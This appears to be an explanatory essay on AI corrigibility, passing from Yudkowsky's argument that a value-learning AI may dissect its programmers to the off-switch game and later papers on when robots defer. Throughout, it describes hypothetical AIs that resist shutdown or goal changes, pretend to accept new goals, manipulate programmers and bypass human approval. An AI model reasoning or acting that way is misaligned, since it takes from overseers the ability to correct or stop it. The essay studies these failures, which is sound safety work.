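# Why an AI that treats correction as evidence about its goal may take its programmers apart

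## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to accept correction, meaning any act by which its programmers stop, redirect or modify it, such as pressing a shutdown button. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists such acts and does not manipulate the people who carry them out. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, say that they proposed corrigibility as a goal in 2014 and that some of the leading AI labs have since adopted it (*"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

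One way to make an AI accept correction seems to take almost no extra work. The programmers make the AI unsure what its goal is, instead of giving it a fixed one, and have it treat their behaviour as evidence about that goal. If they walk towards the shutdown button, the AI should infer that it has been doing the wrong thing, and stop. This proposal can fairly be called naive corrigibility.

In *Hard problem of corrigibility*, a page of the online encyclopedia Arbital, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the proposal fails for a sufficiently advanced agent. Such an agent believes that its goal depends on a physical object, the programmers. He writes that by default it would disassemble that object "to learn everything about it on a molecular level", update on what it found, and "plunge on straight ahead". The agent would be doing what a standard theory of rational choice recommends,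 without any ill will toward the programmers. The argument starts from that theory.

### Utility and correction

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or money, and their scale is arbitrary, so doubling them all or adding five to each changes no preferences. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Given a choice between a certain utility of 6 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, it takes the gamble, because 0.7 × 10 = 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that orthodox decision theory recommends maximising expected utility as the rational response to uncertainty. It also notes some complaints, including that the rule may give implausible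 weight to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

The usual definition of corrigibility comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set four requirements:

- The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
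- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent that it creates must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues want a machine that has no reason to resist its makers. One that has a reason but lacks the means would not satisfy them, since a smarter machine might find the means. For the same reason, they distrust adding a penalty for deception to the utility function. The agent would keep its original motive and look for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that the definition of "deception" misses. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

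### Three agents

Yudkowsky's page runs through three designs, each an attempt to repair the one before.

**The fixed-goal agent** maximises a single utility function, U. Suppose its makers accidentally built a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. If they changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so it has reason to resist the change. Yudkowsky worked through a small example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design document. An AI has three goals, and its programmers want to delete the third. If it blocks the deletion, its future self will pursue all three, and it predicts that all three will be met. If it permits the deletion, it predicts that only two will be met, so it blocks the deletion. Yudkowsky also gives an example of an exception. If programmers will destroy an AI unless it changes its goals, it may do best to change them or, better still for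 its current goals, to pretend to.

Explaining the mistake to such an agent does not help. Even if it understands that its programmers intended some other utility function, U*, it still uses U to evaluate the switch to U*, and so rates the switch as a loss. Soares and colleagues point out that this knowledge can make matters worse, since the agent now has a reason to act as if it were maximising U* until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

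**The averaging agent** has several candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and so on, any of which may be the true one. This sounds humbler. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* shows with a thought experiment how little the humility may amount to. Someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and then blows up the box. If the coin came up heads, the agent's true utility function is U1, and if tails, U2. No observation will ever settle which. From then on the agent behaves exactly as if it had one fixed and certain utility function:

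0.5 × U1 + 0.5 × U2

Suppose an AI manages a valley and cannot find out whether it should value timber (U1) or wildlife (U2). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Plan | U1 (timber) | U2 (wildlife) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wilderness | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed forest | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent plants a mixed forest. The programmers then decide that they want wilderness and move to reprogram the agent. Their plan scores 5 on the averaged function and the agent's scores 6, so the agent has the same kind of reason to resist as the paperclip machine had. It uses its uncertainty only to calculate the average. In Yudkowsky's words, such an agent "sums over all this uncertainty and plunges straight ahead".

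**The learning agent** can resolve its doubt about its goal because its designers have tied the answer to something it can observe. They do this with a meta-utility function, a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate utility function, given the facts of the world. Arbital gives the example of an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a motive to study political history. If the answer depended on facts about its programmers instead, it would have a motive to study them.

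The programmers have become a physical correlate of the goal, meaning a thing whose state varies with the quantity the agent cares about. A thermometer is a physical correlate of temperature. Someone deciding whether to wear a coat uses the thermometer's reading as evidence, but the thermometer has no authority over his decision. If he doubts the reading, he may tap the glass, check the instrument against another one, or open it up to see how it works. Once he is sure of the temperature, he no longer needs the thermometer, and he ignores any later reading that he knows to be wrong.

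The learning agent treats what its programmers do as evidence about its goal. A spoken order is one piece of evidence, and so is a programmer reaching for the shutdown button. The brain that produced the order presumably holds far more information about the goal than any single order conveys. The design ranks orders and brain scans only by how much each reveals. Nothing protects the programmers from a destructive examination unless the candidate utility functions themselves penalize the harm.

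### Where the idea came from

In 2001 Yudkowsky gave an early and detailed account, possibly the first, of the proposal that an AI should treat its programmers' statements as evidence. He called it "external reference semantics". An AI that takes its goals as correct by definition will defend them, as in the case of the three goals, so he wanted the AI to hold its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which he called Friendliness, just as it holds hypotheses about the colour of the sky. The programmers are "external objects that know about the referent", so what they type is evidence about what Friendliness is.

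In his numerical example, an AI is 90% confident that some action X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. In 72,000 of those 90,000, the programmer says "X is Friendly". In the 10,000 worlds where X is unFriendly, the programmer says this by mistake in only 100. When the AI hears the statement, it can discard every world in which the programmer did not make it, and its confidence rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer had said that X was unFriendly, the AI would have become 99.90% sure of that instead. Even if the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises to 95.24%, because programmers are quicker to remark on bad ideas than on good ones.

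The scheme was attractive because openness to correction seemed to follow from the AI's uncertainty, with no special rule to enforce it. An AI that is 90% sure of its description of Friendliness has a reason to resolve the remaining 10% of doubt, and therefore a reason not to cut itself off from people who can tell it more. But this is only a reason to protect a supply of information. After one sentence from the programmer, the AI's remaining doubt about X is about 1 part in 700, so a second sentence can tell it very little more about X.

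Yudkowsky saw some of the danger at the time. He warned that goals with probabilities attached, and no further structure, are just a fixed set of goals with different strengths: "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." The later point about the averaging agent is similar. He also warned that unless the designers took great care, the supposed goals would turn out to be proxies for whatever events or signals could adjust them. He proposed further structure and did not present external reference semantics as sufficient on its own.

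Ten years later Daniel Dewey gave the idea a general mathematical form. Dewey objected to building advanced agents by simple reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, because the signal can come apart from what people value. As LessWrong's *Value Learning* recounts, he proposed to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each that depends on everything the agent has done and observed. Designs of this family go by the name of value learning. In slightly simplified notation, the agent scores an action *a* as follows:

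value(*a*) = Σ*h* P(*h* | *a*) × [ Σ*i* P(U*i* | *h*) × U*i*(*h*) ]

Here *h* is a possible complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(*h* | *a*) is the chance of that history if the agent now does *a*. The part in square brackets is the averaging agent's sum, except that the weights on the candidate utility functions are the ones the agent would hold at the end of *h*, after seeing all the evidence in it.

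That change makes evidence valuable to the agent. The blog post *value learners and wireheading* explains Dewey's rule with a drone that can bring you a sandwich either at work or at home. If the drone thinks the two are equally likely to be right, it has an even chance of success if it flies off at once, but it will succeed nearly every time if it first finds out where you want the sandwich. The formula ranks the history in which it finds out first higher, without any separate instruction to be curious. The formula also has no term for your permission. It scores a phone call, a look at your calendar and a scan of your brain in the same way, by the evidence each adds to *h* and any penalty the candidate utility functions give it.

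### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky's page states the conclusion in a single sentence and leaves most of the steps to the reader. Set out in full, the argument needs these:

1. **An expected-utility maximiser averages out any uncertainty that it cannot resolve.** Once no available evidence could tell U1 from U2, the agent acts on the weighted mixture, and its being unsure gives it no reason to hold back.
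2. **The programmers are evidence about the goal.** The meta-utility function links the true utility function to facts about them, so that their words, their actions and the structure of their brains all carry information.
3. **Studying the programmers can be worth more to the agent than obeying them.** An order reveals only so much. If closer study would reveal more, and the gain exceeds the cost by the agent's own reckoning, the agent studies.
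4. **Once the evidence is in, the programmers' correction carries no further weight, and the agent can foresee this.** An agent is fully updated when it has gathered all the evidence about its true utility function that it considers worth the cost. Deference, which means letting the programmers' decision stand in place of its own choice, then has nothing more to offer it. An agent that expects to reach this state may have a reason to avoid being shut down on the way there.
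5. **The rule that links the programmers to the goal is not exactly right.** An error in the meta-utility function, or misspecification, means that full evidence leads the agent to the wrong goal.
6. **The AI in question does maximise expected utility**, or comes close enough for the other premises to describe it.

The fifth premise explains why the fourth matters. If the rule were perfect, a fully updated agent would be pursuing the right goal, and the programmers would have nothing left to correct. Soares and colleagues describe an agent with an imperfect rule. Its programmers tell it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect that they can simply express their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent learns from people whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it would still resist being turned off by people who want it to stop drugging everyone.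 Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic version, in which an AI built to serve human preferences announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. In both cases the agent is really uncertain and does consult people, but on the wrong question.

A side argument starts from the second premise. If the programmers' behaviour is evidence about the goal, an agent that can study the programmers can perhaps also change them, by persuasion or by cruder means, so that the evidence favours a goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out the conditions under which some types of value-learning agent have this incentive, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In the thermometer example, holding a match under the bulb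 is no use to someone who wants a warm room, but it helps someone whose aim, as written down, is a high reading.

The conclusion is that such an agent can end up taking its programmers apart, not that it must. The third premise compares two quantities, and the comparison may go the other way. For example, a short interview might settle the question, or every candidate utility function might penalize harming people very heavily. In the off-switch game, a small mathematical model of an agent and a person who can turn it off, uncertainty about the goal makes the agent accept being switched off under certain assumptions. Yudkowsky himself describes taking the programmers apart as a default, and he hopes for a different kind of agent, one that reasons as though an outside force were still completing it.

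A reader commenting beneath the Arbital page asks whether an agent would keep to "baby steps" until it knew more if it thought the true utility function probably favours some small target and assigns minus a billion to everything else. That depends on how the candidate utility functions score inaction. If inaction scores zero, every bold act risks a catastrophe, very possibly including dissecting a programmer, and the agent has good reason to wait. If inaction also misses the target, the agent already expects to lose a billion by doing nothing, so it has reason to accept almost any other loss to learn where the target lies.

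## When uncertainty about its goal makes an agent accept correction

Doubt about its goal makes an agent accept correction only if the agent can learn something from the people who correct it. If it can learn nothing more, the first premise follows from arithmetic. Let the agent give each candidate utility function U*i* the probability p*i*, and suppose that no observation will ever change these probabilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

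Σ*i* p*i* × [ Σ*o* P(*o* | *a*) × U*i*(*o*) ] = Σ*o* P(*o* | *a*) × [ Σ*i* p*i* × U*i*(*o*) ]

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes. The left side belongs to an agent with several possible goals. The right side belongs to an agent with one fixed goal, the weighted sum in the brackets. The sides are equal for every action, so these agents always choose alike. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe this as well known for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. They add that it holds only for an agent that cannot learn more about its goal.

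Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value paperclips or staples, and can never find out which. Each goal has diminishing returns, with utility equal to 100 times the square root of the share of the world's metal used for that goal. If the agent makes only paperclips, it scores 100 on one goal and 0 on the other, for an average of 50. If it uses half the metal for each, it scores about 71 on both, so it splits the metal evenly. But if utility rises in proportion to the metal used, and the agent favours paperclips by 51% to 49%, it turns all the metal into paperclips, just as it would if it were certain.

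Huge negative utilities can produce the "baby steps" that the reader who commented on Arbital's page asked about. They lower the average utility the agent expects from acting, but the agent still decides in the same way. Suppose hitting the right target is worth 1, missing it is worth minus a billion, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent stays idle until its probability of a hit passes roughly 0.999999999, and then it acts without consulting anyone. Even while idle, it is not corrigible. If its programmers tried to make it act on their best guess about the target, and it did not regard that guess as evidence, it would expect a disaster and have reason to stop them.

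If doing nothing also counts as a miss, the penalty has no effect. Adding a billion to the value of every outcome doesn't change the agent's preferences, and it makes a miss worth 0 and a hit worth 1,000,000,001. The agent therefore chooses the most likely target, as it would if a hit were worth 1 and a miss 0.

### The off-switch game

The best case for deference lets the agent learn. It comes from the study of assistance games, in which a person and a robot share one utility function but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from what she does. Researchers first called these games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and much of the literature still uses that name. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A robot is considering some action *a*, whose utility to the person is U*a*. She knows U*a*, but she cannot simply write it down for the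 robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It does *a* at once and bypasses her, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- **Wait.** It informs her that it would like to do *a*, and she either allows this or switches the robot off.
- **Switch itself off.** This yields 0.

The payoffs, which both players share, are these:

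| Robot's move | If she would press the switch | If she would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U*a* | U*a* |
| Wait | 0 | U*a* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the person is rational, so that she allows the action when U*a* is zero or more and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting then yields U*a* whenever U*a* is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. In every possible case that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, and the robot does not need to know which case it is in. This is the idea behind Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They define the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, as the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative, and prove that with a rational person

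Δ = min{ E[U*a* | U*a* > 0] × P(U*a* > 0), E[−U*a* | U*a* < 0] × P(U*a* < 0) }

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad. The first quantity in the braces is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, because she lets good actions through. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting, because she prevents harm. The smaller one counts because the robot compares waiting with its better alternative.

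For example, let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The incentive to wait is 6 − 2 = 4, which equals the expected harm she prevents, 0.4 × 10. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good would still wait, but it would gain only 0.1, since acting would yield 9.8 and waiting 9.9.

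Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. The value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it acts. In the example, the person's decision reveals whether U*a* is positive or negative, which is worth 4. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's use of it is informative. In this game, her decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The robot also needs sound beliefs, since Carey (2017) found in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an error in its prior or its model of rewards can remove the incentive to defer.

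### People who make mistakes

Rational people who never err are hard to find. Suppose that the person in the example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The robot now gets +10 only when the action is good and she allows it, and −10 when the action is bad and she allows it anyway:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If she errs one time in ten, waiting yields 5 and the robot still waits. If she errs half the time, waiting yields 1, and the robot does better by bypassing her, which yields 2. The break-even point is *e* = 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that favours acting defers only to someone who errs less often than it would by itself. A robot that was 90% sure the action was good would bypass anyone who erred more than 10% of the time.

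The kind of error matters too. If a person catches every bad action but also blocks half of the good ones, the robot gets 3 by asking, which is still more than it gets by acting without her. If she blocks 70% of the good ones, it gets 1.8 and stops asking. If she approves everything, asking yields the same as acting, so the robot neither gains nor loses by it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that for any beliefs, the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each of these cases. The paper shows this by treating someone who errs as a perfectly rational person who sometimes has the opposite preferences.

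Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It is quite clear what the car should do, and the toddler might press a big red off button for no clear reason, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer one. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would reason about adults in the same way.

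Their Theorem 2 covers the case in which the robot's belief about U*a* is Gaussian, that is, a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U*a*)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U*a*) is the probability that the person allows an action of utility U*a*, and π′ is its slope, or how quickly that probability rises as the action's utility rises. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The term |μ| × P(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random. The other term is what it gains because they are not random. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

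A common model of human error makes the formula easier to use. In this model people rarely get important decisions wrong but often get trivial ones wrong, and the probability of allowing the action is 1 / (1 + exp(−U*a*/β)). A β close to 0 describes a nearly perfect judge, and a very large β describes someone who might as well toss a coin. For this model Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the robot waits if and only if

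|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The action worth +10 or −10 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 96. A robot with a Gaussian belief with the same mean and variance would wait for anyone with a β of up to 24. Someone with a β of 24 misjudges an action worth 10 about 40% of the time, so the Gaussian result nearly matches the break-even point above. If the robot learns more and its variance falls from 96 to 4 while its mean stays at 2, it will wait only for someone with a β of 1 or less, who misjudges an action worth 10 at most about once in 20,000 times. A robot that is certain of U*a* gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and it loses by waiting for anyone else.

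Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined a variant of the game in which the robot sees a noisy signal of what a customer wants. A designer can make the robot more inclined to defer by having it treat the signal as noisier than it is, but this also makes the robot less useful. The robot delivers the most utility when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence supports, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

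### Why the person cannot be a chance event

The theorem depends on how the robot models the person. Suppose it treats her as an ordinary part of its surroundings that allows the action with a fixed probability *q*, whatever U*a* is. Waiting then yields *q* times the expected utility of acting. In the example that is 2*q*, which is less than 2 unless she is certain to agree. The robot never strictly prefers to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning, which may also shut a robot down, but not because the robot was about to make a mistake. A sensible robot would protect itself from that kind of shutdown.

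For such a person, the slope π′ in the formula of Theorem 2 is zero and only the loss remains. The robot is just as uncertain about U*a* as before, so uncertainty alone does not produce deference. Her behaviour must also be connected to the goal, which is the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that capable agents have a standing incentive to make people less likely to overrule them, and it reaches a similar view of the off-switch game. It holds that a human veto is safe from the agent only to the extent that the agent regards it as information about its objective or as a correction of its own errors, and not as interference.

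Both sides of the dispute rely on the second premise, which links people to the goal. That link gives the AI a reason to study people in Yudkowsky's argument and gives the robot a reason to obey in the off-switch game. A critic who rejects the premise to avoid the conclusion that the AI would dissect its programmers also gives up the robot's reason to leave its switch alone.

### Leaving the work to people

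In the off-switch game, the robot's shutdown ends the game with a utility of 0. In practice, the programmers would keep working without the AI, and what they then achieve may be valuable by the AI's own standards. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to make a second argument for deference.

The AI starts with three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, and gives each a probability of one third. Its meta-utility function also links them to human behaviour: in worlds where U2 is the true one, people tend to pursue something that does quite well by U2, and likewise for the others. The AI comes to favour U1 and starts to optimise it. Then it sees the programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that U1 is wrong, which leaves U2 and U3 at 50% each. Arbital gives it five policies: continue with U1, switch to U2, switch to U3, optimise the average of U2 and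 U3, or shut down and let people pursue whatever they in fact value. It prefers to shut down whenever

0.5 × U2(u̅) + 0.5 × U3(u̅) < 0.5 × U2(v2) + 0.5 × U3(v3)

where u̅ is the outcome that the AI reaches by optimising the average, and v2 and v3 are the outcomes that people reach in the worlds where U2 and U3 are true. The important difference between the sides is that u̅ is a single outcome, which has to serve for both worlds. People reach v2 in one world and v3 in the other.

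An AI that is uncertain about its goal can expect a better result from shutting down, even when people are much less capable than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI scores 100 if it optimises the right candidate goal, 0 if it optimises the wrong one, and 55 if it aims for a compromise. If it shuts down, people pursue the right goal and score 60.

| Policy | If U2 is true | If U3 is true | Expected utility |
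|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with U1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Optimise the average | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The AI accepts shutdown because it expects this to achieve more than splitting its own effort between two possible goals, not because it defers to people's authority. People are less skilled and would achieve only 60% of what the AI could if it knew which goal was right, but the AI expects them to pursue the right one.

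Small changes to these numbers reverse the result. If the AI could find a compromise worth 65, it would refuse to shut down. It would also refuse if it thought people had more than a one-in-twelve chance of pursuing the wrong goal and scoring 0, since their expected score would then fall below 55. As Arbital points out, the AI has little reason to defer in the case of paperclips and staples, because a world filled half with each would probably score higher than anything people are likely to do. With the square-root utilities used above, people would have to score more than 71 for the AI to defer.

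Shutdown compares better with guessing when the range of candidates is wider. If the AI has ten equally likely candidates and no useful compromise between them, any single guess is worth 10, while shutdown is still worth 60. Arbital describes a very wide range as realistic for a meta-utility function, which greatly strengthens the case for leaving matters to people who know which candidate is right. But the comparison holds only among these five policies, and Arbital then adds a sixth, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers more evidence and then optimises what it has learned.

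### Later versions of the game

The original game has one round and requires no effort from the person, and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't. Researchers have since relaxed each of these conditions, and often the robot is no longer willing to wait.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions. In the first round the robot proposes one of them, and the person orders it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is worse than shutting down. But the other action might turn out to be better, and 99 rounds remain, so the robot stays on to propose it. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the proposal but stay on. If the person could have said "wait" but orders a shutdown instead, the robot can infer that nothing else it might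 propose is worth staying on for.

A penalty for taking up the person's attention can make the robot act without asking. In the example with +10 and −10, the robot gains 4 by asking, so it will ask if the penalty is less than 4 and act by itself if it is more. Freedman and Gleave do not think this is always bad, since a household robot that asked permission before it touched each sofa cushion would be nearly useless. They also find that the failures in their examples are mostly mild. The disobedient robot usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to do what the person has forbidden. Even so, an agent that refuses an order to shut down has failed the first requirement that Soares and colleagues set.

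A different problem arises when the robot knows something its operator does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to make a high-speed grab from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. Since it expects her to approve, it goes ahead without asking, and the stack most likely topples into the aisle.

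The robot in this story wants what the operator wants and does not resist correction, but it gains nothing by asking her, because her answer would contain no information about the bracket. If they both understood that a question from the robot means danger, she would stop the grab and prevent the accident. Tong calculates that such an understanding would be worth 96 on average, even after subtracting the penalty for asking.

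Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, go further and find cases in which bypassing the person is the best plan for both sides, even though she is perfectly rational and her attention is free. In one of them a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is written for one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

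| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. Her best policy is then to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This plan yields (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 on average, more than any other. It leads to an occasional small loss when legacy code runs on the wrong machine, but it lets her infer that the code is modern whenever the AI asks.

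Garber and colleagues also prove that, in general, if the person's observations already cover everything useful in the AI's, there is an optimal plan in which the AI always defers. If the AI's observations cover everything useful in hers, there is an optimal plan in which it never defers. The AI can therefore do without her if it knows whatever she knows that bears on the decision. This is close to the fourth premise, although the theorem concerns a single decision and does not cover how an AI would get that knowledge.

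An AI can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks the person when she can see only the first digit of the version number, but asks about only one of the two types of code when she can see the whole number. Letting the players talk can also reduce deference. In some games, giving the AI one extra message it can send changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. The expected payoff never falls in these cases, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff is still a worry.

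Agents that would each defer alone may not all defer when they operate together. Agrawal and colleagues study two agents, each of which would wait for approval if the other were switched off. If the effects of their actions simply add up, both agents also wait when they operate together. If the actions interact, so that the joint result is more or less than the sum of their separate effects, in some cases at least one agent prefers not to wait. This is roughly because the interaction changes what an agent's own action contributes, which changes the calculation that led it to wait.

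Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues for a broader negative result: no single reward function makes an agent meet all the standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down, can replace its reward with a larger one, and can reach states that people regard as catastrophic but its reward function scores as positive. This result is compatible with Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot in the off-switch game is right about the range of things the person might want, whereas Nayebi's agent has a reward that is wrong about catastrophes from the start. But it suggests that Theorem 1 depends heavily on the robot being right about that range.

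*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) gives a more encouraging result. It studies a person and a robot who build a shape together from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each player has one left to add. The shape could be A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, so she puts her block at the side.

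An ordinary learning robot assumes that she does whatever the task requires. Her move was the only correct one for A and one of two correct ones for B, so it counts two to one in favour of A. If the robot began with probability *b* that she wanted A, it now believes this with probability 2*b* / (1 + *b*). For *b* = 0.2 that is one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If she had put her own block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted B. Whenever *b* is below one third, she has no move that gets her the shape she wants, even though the robot is uncertain and updates its beliefs correctly.

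Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses her moves partly to teach it. If she wanted B, she could have made that clear by putting her block on top. She didn't, so the robot infers that she wants A. If she is rational enough, its confidence in A approaches 100%, whatever it was at the start. They prove that this single round of reasoning is optimal in any game where each goal has its own unmistakable signal and the person loses nothing by sending it, but they demonstrate the method only on the block-building task.

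This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because it describes favourable conditions in which one ordinary action reveals the whole goal, so the robot has no reason to investigate the person further. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use "corrigible" in a narrower sense than Soares and colleagues do. They mean that the person can steer the robot to any of her possible goals, whatever it believed at the outset. Once she has done so, the robot follows the plan it would have followed if it had known the goal from the start. Their model assumes that her goal never changes. If she did change her mind after placing her block, her next move could not change the belief of a robot that was already fully certain of A.

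## Why studying the programmers can be worth more than obeying them

In the off-switch game, the robot learns about its goal only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot had other sources of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

The sixth policy on Arbital's list, in which the AI avoids shutdown and learns more before it acts, takes the same approach. In the earlier example with two equally likely goals, U2 and U3, the best compromise scored 55 and shutting down scored 60. An AI that first found out which goal was right could score 100.

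Designers could try to remove this option by making the AI believe that people's behaviour will never reveal the answer, but Arbital explains that this would remove the AI's reason to accept shutdown. The AI accepts shutdown only because it expects people to do one thing if U2 is true and another if U3 is true, which means it can learn which is true by watching them. If people would instead do the same thing in both cases, and that would score 60 by either standard, the AI could copy them and score 60 without shutting down, so 55 would not have been the best compromise.

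### Why free information never hurts

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer a better-informed estimate of a horse's chances. One estimate might consider only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another might consider many more facts about the race, yet each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, proving that someone who maximises expected utility never lowers it by making a free observation before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a 1954 book by the statistician L. J. Savage.

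The proof is short. Let the agent give each candidate utility function U*i* the probability p*i*, and let P(*e* | *i*) be the chance of observing the result *e* if U*i* is the true one. For each result *e* and action *a*, define

*f*(*e*, *a*) = Σ*i* p*i* × P(*e* | *i*) × U*i*(*a*)

This is what the agent's expected utility gains from the cases in which it would see *e* and do *a*. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all results, so the best it can get is max*a* Σ*e* *f*(*e*, *a*). An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result, and gets Σ*e* max*a* *f*(*e*, *a*). Call the best action without the observation *a**. For every result, the largest value of *f*(*e*, *a*) is at least *f*(*e*, *a**). Adding these up over all the results gives

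Σ*e* max*a* *f*(*e*, *a*) ≥ Σ*e* *f*(*e*, *a**) = max*a* Σ*e* *f*(*e*, *a*)

An agent that gathers information before acting can still do whatever it would have done otherwise. The information helps unless the same action is best whatever the agent learns.

In the example with U2 and U3, an answer from the programmers that is right 80% of the time raises the AI's expected utility from 55 to 80, because the AI then pursues whichever goal the answer favours. An answer that is right only 55% of the time leaves it at 55, because the compromise is still as good as any other option. The theorem also applies to each further observation. Once the AI has heard an order, looking at the brain that produced it cannot lower its expected utility either, as long as looking uses up nothing the AI values.

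### Where the theorem fails

Taking people apart uses time and resources, so the theorem alone cannot establish Yudkowsky's third premise. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms lists several other conditions of the theorem that are easy to overlook. One is that the observation must not alter what the agent wants to know about. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but uses it up by lighting it to check.

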